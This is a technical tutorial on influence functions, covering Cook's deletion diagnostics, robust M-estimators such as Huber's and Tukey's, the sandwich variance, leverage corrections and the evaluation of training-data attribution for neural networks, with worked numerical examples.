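# Influence functions for M-estimators and deep networks: estimating how one training point shifts learned parameters

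## Background: fitted models and the effect of one observation

An influence function estimates how much a fitted model's parameters would change if one observation were removed from the data. How badly the model fits an observation is a poor guide to the size of that change. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) examined a regression of total employment on six economic variables, with one row of data for each year from 1947 to 1962. The regression fitted 1956 worst, relative to the error expected for each year, but 1951 had the largest effect on the coefficients. Removing 1951 would move the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region around the original estimate, while removing 1956 would move it much less.

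To measure an observation's effect, we can delete it and fit the model again. This is easy for a linear regression on sixteen rows, and not even necessary, because the new fit can be calculated algebraically from the full one. Most other models have no such shortcut, so studying all n observations takes n more fits. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call this "prohibitively slow". One of their training sets held 55,000 images of handwritten digits; if each fit took an hour, refitting for every image would take more than six years. For a large language model, even one extra training run is a major expense.

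Decades before the method was applied to neural networks, statisticians had found a way to estimate this effect with less computation than refitting. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative, in order to measure how much a small amount of bad data can change an estimate. At Bell Laboratories, Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derived the same quantity from the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a statistic by omitting each observation in turn. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero; Jaeckel instead lowered the weight slightly and took the limit. In regression, Cook's deletion measure led to a body of diagnostics, for which the standard reference is Cook and Weisberg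 (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks in 2017. A year later, Giordano (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, revived Jaeckel's version for machine learning more broadly. The paper gives explicit error bounds for finite samples and reports running times that can be ten times shorter than repeated refitting.

### Parameters, losses and minima

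A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which the vector θ collects. A straight line has two of them, a slope and an intercept, and a large language model has billions. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one observation z. Averaging it over the n observations in the data gives the average training loss,

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

and fitting or training the model means searching for the θ that makes this average as small as possible. The value that the search returns is θ̂.

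The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At θ̂, which minimizes the average training loss, the average gradient is zero. The gradients of individual observations generally are not zero, so each observation alone would shift the parameters away from θ̂, but together the gradients cancel. Deleting an observation removes its gradient from the sum, and the parameters have to move until the remaining gradients cancel again.

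How far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. To correct the same imbalance in the gradient, the parameters move a short way along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue and a long way along one with an eigenvalue near zero. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in that direction, so the point is not a minimum. Koh and Liang describe the inverse of the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one. If every eigenvalue is positive at every θ, the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum.

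An M-estimator minimises a sum of per-observation losses L(z, θ), or solves the matching estimating equation, which requires the scores ψ(z, θ) to sum to zero over the sample. For a loss, ψ = −∇L. The M stands for "maximum-likelihood-type", after the best-known member of the class.

The simplest case is the mean. With the loss ½(z − θ)², the score is z − θ, and the scores sum to zero exactly when θ is the average of the data. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the minimum is unique and the curvature can always be inverted.

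Logistic regression predicts one of two labels from a vector of inputs x. With the labels coded as y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)), where θᵀx is the weighted sum of the inputs. No formula gives θ̂, but a numerical solver finds it reliably. The minimum exists and is unique if no input is a linear combination of the others and no weighted sum separates the two labels perfectly. Adding a small penalty on the size of θ removes the need for both conditions.

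A neural network trained to a minimum of its average loss is also formally an M-estimator. Koh and Liang derive their formula by assuming that θ̂ minimises the average training loss and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. Strict convexity is the assumption that fits a network worst, because the loss surface has flat directions and many low points rather than a single minimum. Training also commonly stops before it reaches any of these low points.

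### Adding and removing weight

To turn deletion into a derivative, one needs a quantity that can vary smoothly between "present" and "absent". The weight on the observation does this. Take the average training loss and add an extra ε of the loss on one observation z:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 the minimum is the original θ̂. Throughout, a positive ε means added weight. Removing the observation z means setting ε = −1/n, which cancels its weight of 1/n in the average. The other observations keep the weight 1/n, whereas a fresh fit would give them 1/(n − 1), but multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant does not move its minimum. For example, the mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. Setting ε = −1/3 for the observation 9 removes its term, and the minimum moves to 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

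The influence function is the derivative of the minimising θ with respect to ε at ε = 0. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the deletion estimate, the predicted change in the parameters when z is removed. The estimate is therefore a linear extrapolation from z's full weight to zero. For a well-behaved loss, it is accurate when n is large, because the weight changes by only 1/n.

Often we care less about the parameters than about how the model behaves on a particular test example, called the query. We can then differentiate the query's loss, instead of the parameters, with respect to the training point's weight. If this influence is negative, the training point helps, because giving it more weight lowers the query's loss and deleting it raises that loss.

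Sign conventions differ between papers. Jaeckel's ε is a reduction in weight, so the derivative enters the deletion formula with the opposite sign. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits the minus sign that the influence score has when it is defined by adding weight. Readers need to check the convention before comparing published scores, because a reversed sign makes the most helpful training points look like the most harmful ones.

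### Leave-one-out retraining and the linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining directly checks an estimate of one observation's effect by deleting that observation, fitting the model again, and measuring what changed. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on the handwritten digits. They picked one misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn and plotted the actual change in loss against the predicted change. Points along the diagonal mean that the prediction has the right sign and size.

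Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining of a network takes a lot of computation, which is why an estimate is useful. It is also noisy. Two training runs on the same data differ when the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and that difference can be larger than the effect of removing one example from tens of thousands.

Park and colleagues proposed a different test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They had considered other ways to judge attribution methods, the general name for procedures that give each training point a score for its importance to a query. Looking at the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and success at a side task such as finding mislabelled data depends too much on the task. A good method, they argued, should predict what the model would output if it had learned from a different part of the data. To compute the LDS, one proceeds as follows:

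1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the training points in that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs, and average the result over many queries.

Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries, and trained several models on each subset with different random seeds. With five seeds per subset, that is 500 training runs, but the same runs are used to score every attribution method compared.

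Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, first replaces each number by its position in the ordering, so it measures only whether the two lists agree about which outcomes are larger. Suppose the actual outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The rank correlation is 1, and the Pearson correlation is about 0.82. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves the LDS unchanged, so a high score is no evidence that the predicted changes have the right size. Pearson correlation only partly fixes this, because predictions that are all ten times too large still score 1. Checking the size requires plots like Koh and Liang's.

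Step 3 has another limitation, because a sum of individual scores cannot represent interactions between observations. If two training images are near-copies, deleting either may change almost nothing while deleting both changes a great deal, and no pair of fixed scores can express that. In an experiment with eight groups of training data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* compared summed scores with direct predictions for whole subsets, and summing lowered the rank correlation for every nonlinear model in the comparison. Influence functions are also additive, since a first-order approximation in the observation weights is a sum over observations, so the additive form of the LDS suits them. But the LDS uses subsets that leave out a sizeable share of the data at once, so a method that predicts those subsets accurately may still be inaccurate for a single deletion, or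 the reverse.

Randomness in training also pulls the LDS down. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported that scores rose when each subset had more seeds, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive by how much. Let λ be the variance in a model's output due to random seeds, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let R be the number of seeds averaged for each subset. For the Pearson version of the score,

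measured LDS = noise-free LDS / √(1 + λ/R).

Using more subsets does not fix this, because the noise is in the outputs used as ground truth. The effect varies widely between benchmarks. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, Vary and colleagues estimate a median λ of 3.43. At that ratio, even a perfect method would get an LDS of only about 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task, λ is 0.19 and the five-seed ceiling is about 0.98. An LDS of 0.5 therefore means something quite different on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI. Older published scores, which use a small, fixed number of seeds, also understate how well the methods track the average retrained model.

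Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating its variance from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting it. This reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also computed the LDS with both Pearson and Spearman correlations for 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of runs, and the two differed by about 0.02 at most.

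## Defining the influence function through an estimating equation

So far, ε has been extra weight on one observation in a particular dataset. Statisticians define the influence function for any probability distribution, and a dataset is a special case. The general definition lets us compare estimators without choosing a sample first, and it leads to a formula for the variance of an estimate.

### Estimators as functions of a distribution

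An estimator turns data into a number or a vector. When the order of the observations does not matter, we can think of it as a statistical functional, a rule T that turns a probability distribution F into a number or a vector. For the mean, T(F) is the expected value under F. For the median, T(F) is the point with half the probability on either side.

A sample of n observations corresponds to the empirical distribution Fₙ, which puts probability 1/n on each one. T(Fₙ) is the ordinary estimate from the sample, and T(F) is the population quantity it estimates. Nagy (2025) notes in *Robust Statistical Methods* that Fₙ discards the order of the observations, so the approach does not suit time series.

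To find the effect of an observation z, move a small fraction ε of the probability onto that single point:

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εδ_z,

where δ_z is the distribution with all its probability at z. The influence function is the derivative of the estimate along this path:

IF(z) = dT(F_ε)/dε at ε = 0.

The mean of F_ε is (1 − ε)μ + εz, where μ is the mean of F, so the influence function of the mean is z − μ. The variance of F_ε is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(z − μ)², and its derivative at ε = 0 gives the influence function of the variance, (z − μ)² − σ². This is negative when z lies within one standard deviation of the mean, because adding weight near the mean reduces the spread.

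The closest finite-sample equivalent is the sensitivity curve, which is the change in the estimate from adding an observation z to a sample of n, multiplied by n + 1. This uses ε = 1/(n + 1) instead of taking the limit as ε goes to 0. For the mean, the result is exactly z minus the sample mean, but for most other estimators it only approaches the influence function as n grows. Deleting an observation corresponds to a small negative ε.

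In the earlier definition, adding weight ε to an observation leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas F_ε multiplies them by 1 − ε to keep the total probability at 1. This difference does not affect the derivative for an M-estimator.

### Differentiating the estimating equation

For an M-estimator, θ = T(F) solves the estimating equation E[ψ(Z, θ)] = 0, where Z is a random observation from F and E is the average over F. When F is the empirical distribution, the scores ψ(Zᵢ, θ) sum to zero over the sample. Nagy derives the influence function for a single parameter, and *Robust Analysis of M-Estimators of Nonlinear Models* (Neugebauer, 1996) derives it for a vector of parameters.

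1. Write θ_ε for T(F_ε), the solution under the mixed distribution. Its estimating equation has one part from F and one from the point z:

   (1 − ε) E[ψ(Z, θ_ε)] + ε ψ(z, θ_ε) = 0.

2. Differentiate with respect to ε, which appears both in the weights and inside θ_ε:

   −E[ψ(Z, θ_ε)] + (1 − ε) E[∂ψ(Z, θ_ε)/∂θ] dθ_ε/dε + ψ(z, θ_ε) + ε [∂ψ(z, θ_ε)/∂θ] dθ_ε/dε = 0.

3. Set ε = 0. The last term vanishes because of its factor ε. The first becomes −E[ψ(Z, θ)], which is zero because θ solves the original equation. Since dθ_ε/dε is now IF(z), what remains is

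   E[∂ψ/∂θ] IF(z) + ψ(z, θ) = 0.

4. Define M = −E[∂ψ/∂θ] and solve:

   IF(z) = M⁻¹ψ(z, θ).

Differentiating the factor 1 − ε produces only the first term in step 2, which is zero. Adding weight to z therefore has the same first-order effect whether or not the other weights shrink to compensate.

Extra weight on z moves the left side of the estimating equation away from zero in proportion to the score ψ(z, θ). Multiplying the score by M⁻¹ gives the change in θ, per unit of added weight, that brings the left side back to zero.

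If the scores come from a loss, then ψ = −∇L and ∂ψ/∂θ = −∇²L. M is then the expected matrix of second derivatives, and for the empirical distribution this is the Hessian H of the average training loss. The result is

IF(z) = −H⁻¹∇L(z),

the formula that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks. For the mean, it gives z − θ again.

Multiplying ψ by an invertible matrix C doesn't change the estimator, as *The Calculus of M-Estimation* (Stefanski and Boos, 2001) points out. The influence function doesn't change either, because M becomes CM and C cancels from M⁻¹ψ. For example, doubling a loss doubles both the gradient and the Hessian, so every influence stays the same.

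### Four estimators of the center

Estimating the center of a distribution shows how much the choice of ψ matters. Here ψ depends only on the residual u = z − θ, and four common choices are:

- the mean, with ψ(u) = u;
- the median, with ψ(u) = sign(u), which is 1 for positive residuals and −1 for negative ones;
- Huber's estimator, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, with ψ(u) = u up to a distance k from zero and ±k beyond it;
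- Tukey's biweight, with ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² up to a distance c and zero beyond it.

Common settings are k = 1.345 and c = 4.685, for data whose spread is 1. At the standard normal distribution, all four estimators have θ = 0, so the influence function is ψ(z)/M. For Huber's estimator, ψ has slope 1 between −k and k and slope 0 outside, so M is the probability that an observation falls between −k and k, about 0.821. The largest influence is then 1.345/0.821, or about 1.637.

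| Estimator | Influence at z = 0.1 | z = 1 | z = 3 | z = 10 | Largest influence | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | unbounded | 100% |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.253 | 64% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.637 | 95% |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.770 | 95% |

Efficiency is the large-sample variance of the mean, the best estimator for normal data, divided by that of the estimator in question. The median has the smallest bound on influence of the four, but its variance is 57% higher than the mean's. An observation just above the center influences the median as much as one at 10, because only the side it falls on matters. Huber's estimator approaches the median as k shrinks to zero and the mean as k grows. The biweight's influence peaks at a distance of about 2.1 and falls back to zero at 4.685.

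The ranking by efficiency depends on the data being exactly normal. Nagy considers a mixture in which a fraction of the observations comes from a normal distribution with the same center but three times the standard deviation. Once that fraction passes about 10%, the median is more efficient than the mean. If the standard deviation is five times as large, 2.6% is enough. Contamination like this is hard to see because even at 15%, with three times the standard deviation, the density of the mixture looks much like a normal curve.

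There are two separate arguments for Huber's choice of ψ, and the *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) presents both. Hampel's approach fixes a bound on the influence function and looks for the smallest variance at the normal distribution, and the solution is Huber's estimator. Huber's own approach allows a fraction ε of the data to come from any symmetric distribution and minimizes the worst variance that can result. This leads to the same ψ, with k given by

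2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By this formula, k = 1.345 is the best choice for contamination of about 5.8%. The estimator's large-sample variance, multiplied by n, then stays below about 1.29 whatever the contaminating distribution is, while the mean's has no limit.

### Gross-error sensitivity and breakdown

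The column of largest influences in the table lists the gross-error sensitivity,

γ* = sup |IF(z)|, over all possible z.

*The change-of-variance function of M-estimators of scale under general contamination* (Genton and Rousseeuw, 1995) describes γ* as the worst influence that a small amount of contamination can have. An estimator with a finite γ* has bounded influence and is also called B-robust, where B stands for bias. Since M does not depend on z, an M-estimator has bounded influence exactly when its ψ is bounded.

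For a small ε, the worst shift in the estimate is roughly εγ*. If 1% of a normal sample is contaminated, Huber's estimator can therefore move by at most about 0.016 standard deviations, while the mean can move by any amount.

Estimators of spread differ even more. At the standard normal, Genton and Rousseeuw give the influence function of the standard deviation around a known center as ½(z² − 1), which grows with the square of the distance and reaches 49.5 at z = 10. An alternative is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the center, rescaled to agree with the standard deviation for normal data. Its influence never exceeds 1.166 in absolute value.

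Gross-error sensitivity measures the effect of a vanishingly small amount of bad data, while the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single observation can move it arbitrarily far in a sample of any size. The median has a breakdown point of one half. Nagy derives the breakdown point of any location M-estimator whose ψ never decreases. It is zero if ψ is unbounded, and one half if ψ is bounded and its upper and lower limits are equally far from zero, as with Huber's. Unequal limits lower the breakdown point. For example, the first quartile is an M-estimator with limits in the ratio 3 to 1, and its breakdown point is one quarter.

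The influence function does not determine the breakdown point, because estimators with identical influence functions can break down at very different fractions of bad data. For example, the trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the observations at each end and averages the rest. At the standard normal, its influence function is linear with slope 1/(1 − 2α) between the two cut-off points and constant beyond them. With α = 0.0893, the cut-offs are ±1.345 and the slope is 1/0.821, so the curve is exactly that of Huber's estimator. The two estimators therefore have the same gross-error sensitivity and large-sample variance, but the trimmed mean breaks down when 8.9% of the data are bad, whereas Huber's estimator breaks down only at 50%.

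Neugebauer relates gross-error sensitivity to the breakdown point with a bias curve, which plots the worst shift in the estimate against the fraction of contamination. Gross-error sensitivity is the slope of this curve at zero contamination, and the breakdown point is the fraction at which the curve becomes infinite. The slope at zero does not determine the breakdown point.

The whole curve is easy to calculate for the median of a standard normal. The worst contamination lies entirely on one side, so the median b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½. The straight-line prediction for b is 1.253ε.

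| Contamination ε | Actual shift | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 0.50 | infinite | 0.627 |

The *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a rule of thumb from Hampel, Ronchetti, Rousseeuw and Stahel for simple location models. The linear prediction tends to be accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, the prediction is 13% too low at the first limit (12.5% contamination) and 27% too low at the second (25%). The rule is rough, and it fails for the mean, whose breakdown point is zero even though its response to ε is exactly linear.

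### The sandwich variance

The influence function also gives the variance of an estimate. The empirical distribution Fₙ is close to F when n is large, and each observation contributes 1/n of it. Adding up the first-order effects of all the observations gives

T(Fₙ) − T(F) ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(zᵢ).

The right-hand side is an average of independent terms. Each has expected value zero, since E[IF] = M⁻¹E[ψ] = 0. By the central limit theorem, √n times the error in the estimate is approximately normal, with covariance matrix

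V = E[IF(Z) IF(Z)ᵀ] = M⁻¹QM⁻ᵀ, where Q = E[ψψᵀ]

and M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. The covariance of the estimate itself is V/n. Statisticians call V the sandwich matrix, with Q as the meat between two slices of M⁻¹. For a single parameter, V is E[ψ²]/M², which is how one obtains the efficiencies in the table of location estimators. For Huber's estimator, E[ψ²] is about 0.710 and M² about 0.675, so V is 1.053 and the efficiency is 1/1.053, or 95%.

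Replacing the expectations in V with sample averages and θ with θ̂ gives an estimate of V from data. The same estimate comes from computing each observation's influence on the fit, taking the outer product of that influence with itself (its square when there is one parameter), and averaging over the observations. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife also gives this estimate.

In maximum likelihood, ψ is the derivative of the log-likelihood. If the assumed model is correct, M and Q both equal the Fisher information matrix, and V reduces to its inverse, the textbook formula. If the model is wrong, M and Q generally differ, and Stefanski and Boos recommend the full sandwich. For example, the influence function of the variance σ² is (z − μ)² − σ², so V = μ₄ − σ⁴, where μ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean. For normal data, μ₄ = 3σ⁴ and V = 2σ⁴. For the Laplace distribution,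 which has heavier tails, μ₄ = 6σ⁴ and V = 5σ⁴, so someone who assumed Laplace data were normal would report a standard error 37% too small.

The existence of the influence function does not guarantee that the approximation behind the sandwich variance formula is good. The influence function is a derivative along each separate path from F to a point mass at z, but Fₙ differs from F in a random direction. Nagy describes a stronger condition, Fréchet differentiability, that does guarantee a good approximation. However, even the mean and the median fail to satisfy it, although their variance formulas are correct. Hadamard differentiability is weaker than Fréchet differentiability but stronger than having a derivative along each path, and it is usually easier to prove than Fréchet differentiability.

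Stefanski and Boos call the vanishing of the remainder "the hard part to prove", but say it holds in most regular situations when ψ is smooth enough and the number of parameters p stays fixed as n grows. According to the *Short course on robust statistics*, Huber's 1973 analysis of robust regression let p grow with n, provided p³/n goes to zero. With 100 parameters, p³ is a million, so n must be much larger than a million for the ratio to be small. These conditions are for the normal approximation across repeated samples. Estimating how one observation affects an existing fit does not require p³/n to be small.

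### Conditions for the formula

The derivation assumes that the estimating equation has a unique root, since otherwise T(F) is ambiguous. It assumes that M is invertible, that the scores are differentiable in θ, and that the derivative and expectation can be exchanged. The root must also change smoothly with ε, which holds for any root followed from ε = 0 if the scores are smooth and M is invertible.

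If M is not invertible, θ can move in some direction without changing the average score to first order. The equation M IF(z) = ψ(z, θ) then has either no solution, in which case the derivative does not exist, or infinitely many, in which case the equation does not determine the derivative.

Nagy gives an example in which the root is not unique either. Half of the probability is spread evenly between −2 and −1, and the other half between 1 and 2. Any point from −1 to 1 is a median, and the density there is zero. In samples with an odd number of observations, the sample median falls in whichever interval contains more of them. It keeps switching between the two intervals as the sample grows, so it does not converge.

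The median does not satisfy the differentiability condition even for well-behaved data. Its score, sign(z − θ), is flat except for a jump at θ = z. The average of its derivatives is therefore zero wherever the derivatives exist, which would make M zero and the influence infinite. But the average score is smooth even though the individual scores are not. If F has cumulative distribution function F(θ) and density f, then

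E[sign(Z − θ)] = 1 − 2F(θ),

and the derivative of this with respect to θ is −2f(θ). Taking the expectation first and differentiating afterwards gives M = 2f(m) at the median m, and

IF(z) = sign(z − m)/(2f(m)).

At the standard normal, f(0) is 0.399, which gives the value 1.253 in the table. Nagy uses this reversal of the order, as do Stefanski and Boos. The reversal also handles the corners in Huber's ψ, where the slope changes abruptly from 1 to 0, provided no observation falls exactly on a corner.

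The reversal works because F has a density, which a finite sample lacks. In a sample, the average of the signs is a step function of θ, with zero slope between observations and an undefined slope at each of them. We therefore cannot find an observation's influence on the sample median by differentiating the sample's own estimating equation. Stefanski and Boos suggest estimating the density with a smoothing method or replacing ψ with a smooth approximation. Huber's estimator rarely has this problem, since M can be estimated by the share of residuals between −k and k.

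### Redescending scores and several roots

The biweight has a redescending ψ, which rises near the origin and then falls back toward zero. An observation beyond the rejection point, here 4.685, has no influence. This is useful when distant observations are likely to be errors. But because ψ falls, the average score can cross zero more than once, so the estimating equation can have several roots.

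Maximum likelihood can have the same problem. For the center of a Cauchy distribution, the score is 2u/(1 + u²), which is bounded and falls toward zero at large distances. Nagy notes that the estimate may not be unique. With two observations, at −3 and 3, the equation has roots at 0 and ±√8 (about ±2.83). The two outer roots both maximize the likelihood, and the root at 0 is a local minimum.

The biweight's estimating equation can have several roots, and an observation's influence depends on which root is taken as the estimate. For the observations −1, 0, 1, 10 and 11, with the spread fixed at 1, one root is 0, where the residuals of the first three observations balance and the last two are beyond the rejection point. Another is 10.5, where the last two balance and the first three are beyond the rejection point. A third root, 5.5, is halfway between the groups.

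| Root | Total loss | M | Influence of the observation at 1 | Influence of the observation at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest minimum) | 8.27 | 0.495 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 5.5 (maximum) | 18.29 | −0.112 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 10.5 (higher minimum) | 11.22 | 0.373 | 0 | −1.31 |

The same observation has zero influence at one minimum and a large influence at the other, so an influence value is meaningful only together with the root at which it was computed. At the root 5.5, M is negative because the loss curves downward. The formula still gives the correct derivative of that root, but extra weight on the observation at 10 moves the root away from 10. Very distant values of θ also solve the equation, because every observation is then beyond the rejection point and has a score of zero. One must therefore check that a root is a minimum of the loss.

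Suppose the estimate is the minimum with the lowest loss, and we add a second observation at 10. The new observation has zero influence at the root 0, and that root does not move. But the loss there rises to 11.93, while the other minimum shifts to about 10.3 and has a loss of 11.30. The estimate therefore jumps from 0 to about 10.3. The derivative describes only how a single root moves, so it cannot be used to predict a switch to another root.

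In practice, the minimum a numerical solver finds depends on where it starts. If it started at 0, it would stay there after the new observation arrives, so the influence of zero would be correct for that procedure. Statisticians usually start from another robust estimate. The *Short course on robust statistics* describes such a method for regression, the MM-estimator, which uses an initial fit to estimate the spread of the errors before minimizing the final loss. Neural networks have many more minima, and the one found also depends on the starting point.

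## Computing influence for regression and other parametric models

With real data, the empirical distribution Fₙ takes the place of F, and the expectations in the influence formula become averages over the sample. To estimate how a fitted model would change without the observation zᵢ:

1. Fit the model to all n observations to get θ̂.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) of each observation's loss.
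3. Average the observations' matrices of second derivatives at θ̂ to get the Hessian H.
4. Solve Hv = ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) for v. The influence function at zᵢ is −v.
5. Set ε = −1/n. The deletion estimate is v/n, which is (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

The predicted change in a query's loss is the inner product of v/n with the gradient of that loss. Since the gradients sum to zero at θ̂, the deletion estimates sum to zero over the whole sample. If they don't, the solver probably stopped before it reached the minimum, or the code has a bug.

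Only the first step involves fitting. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training points and p parameters, which is trivial for a regression with ten coefficients. For a network with millions of parameters, H is too large to form, so step 4 needs approximate solvers.

The same steps work for an estimating equation that does not come from a loss, with −ψ replacing the gradient and M replacing H. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) applies them to one such case, instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

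### Least squares and leverage

For linear regression with the loss ½(y − θᵀx)², the gradient at θ̂ is −xe, where e = y − θ̂ᵀx is the residual. The Hessian is S/n, where S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The factors of n cancel, and the deletion estimate is

−S⁻¹x e.

To be influential, an observation thus needs a nonzero residual, because a point exactly on the fitted line does not shift the coefficients. Its inputs must also lie in a direction where the other observations vary little, because S⁻¹ is large there and the other data constrain the coefficients only weakly.

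We can test the estimate on a regression with one coefficient, y = θx, fitted to the four points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 0). The first three points lie on a line of slope 1, and the last one lowers the fitted slope. Since S = Σx² = 1 + 4 + 9 + 36 = 50 and Σxy = 14, θ̂ = 14/50 = 0.28.

| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Deletion estimate | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.0144 | −0.0147 |
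| (2, 2) | 1.44 | 0.08 | −0.0576 | −0.0626 |
| (3, 3) | 2.16 | 0.18 | −0.1296 | −0.1580 |
| (6, 0) | −1.68 | 0.72 | 0.2016 | 0.7200 |

The estimate is almost exact for the first point. For the last point, it predicts that the slope will rise by 0.20, but the slope actually rises by 0.72, from 0.28 to 1. If the last point has weight w instead of 1, the slope is 14/(14 + 36w). The influence function uses the derivative of this curve at w = 1, but the curve gets steeper as w falls. At w = ½ the slope has already risen by 0.158, compared with a linear prediction of 0.101. The last point supplies 36 of the 50 units of curvature in S, so deleting it leaves only 14, but the deletion estimate still divides by 50.

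Leverage measures this effect. The leverage of an observation is

h = xᵀS⁻¹x,

which is also the amount by which its fitted value rises when its own response rises by one. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the observations add up to p, the number of coefficients. To find the exact effect of a deletion, replace S by S − xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, gives

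(S − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = S⁻¹x/(1 − h),

so the exact change is the deletion estimate divided by 1 − h. For the last point, 0.2016/0.28 = 0.72, and for the first, −0.0144/0.98 = −0.0147.

In least squares, the deletion estimate therefore always has the right sign but is too small by a fraction equal to the leverage. The average leverage is p/n. With ten coefficients and 10,000 observations, the estimates are too small by 0.1% on average, which is negligible. With half as many coefficients as observations, a typical estimate is about half the true effect. If the leverage is 1, as in models that fit every training response exactly, the correction divides by zero.

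Adding an observation produces the opposite error, an overestimate. A second copy of (6, 0) lowers the slope by 0.117, but the influence function predicts a drop of 0.202. The correct divisor for an addition is 1 + h, which is 1.72 here.

### Cook's distance and DFBETA

Regression software usually reports these deletion effects under other names. DFBETA is the original coefficient minus the coefficient without the observation, so it has the opposite sign to the changes in the table. For the last point, it is −0.72. DFBETAS is DFBETA divided by the coefficient's standard error, which allows comparisons between coefficients in different units.

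A regression with many coefficients has a DFBETA for each of them. Cook's distance combines them into a single number,

D = (θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ)ᵀS(θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ)/(p s²) = e²h/(p s²(1 − h)²),

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the fit without observation i and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. The second form needs only the original fit, which is why Cook had no need to run sixteen more regressions on the employment data. In the example, s² is 3.36. The third point has the largest residual but a Cook's distance of only 0.37, while the last point's distance is 7.71.

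Leaving out the leverage correction matters more here than for a single coefficient, because the factor 1 − h is squared. Without the correction, the last point's distance would be 0.60. An analyst who used this uncorrected value and followed the common rule of thumb of inspecting observations with a distance above 1 would miss the point that determines the slope.

### Logistic regression and the Newton step

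In logistic regression with labels y = 1 and y = −1, let r be the probability that the fitted model gives to the wrong label, and q the probability that it gives to the label 1. The gradient is −r y x, and the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The deletion estimate has the same two factors as in least squares. The error probability r replaces the residual, so an example the model classifies correctly and confidently has almost no influence. The curvature comes mainly from examples the model is uncertain about, since q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½.

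Koh and Liang tested each factor's contribution by leaving it out of the calculation. Their model distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the query was an image of a 7. Without the error probability, the scores overstated the influence of many training images. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help and every training 1 appeared to harm. This is an artifact of the inputs, since pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images cannot be negative either. The full formula showed that many training 7s were harmful to the query.

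An intercept-only model is simple enough to check by hand. If 4 of 20 observations have the label 1, then q = 0.2 and θ̂ = log(4/16) = −1.386.

| Observation removed | Deletion estimate | Divided by 1 − h | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with label 1 | −0.250 | −0.263 | −0.288 |
| One with label −1 | 0.0625 | 0.0658 | 0.0645 |

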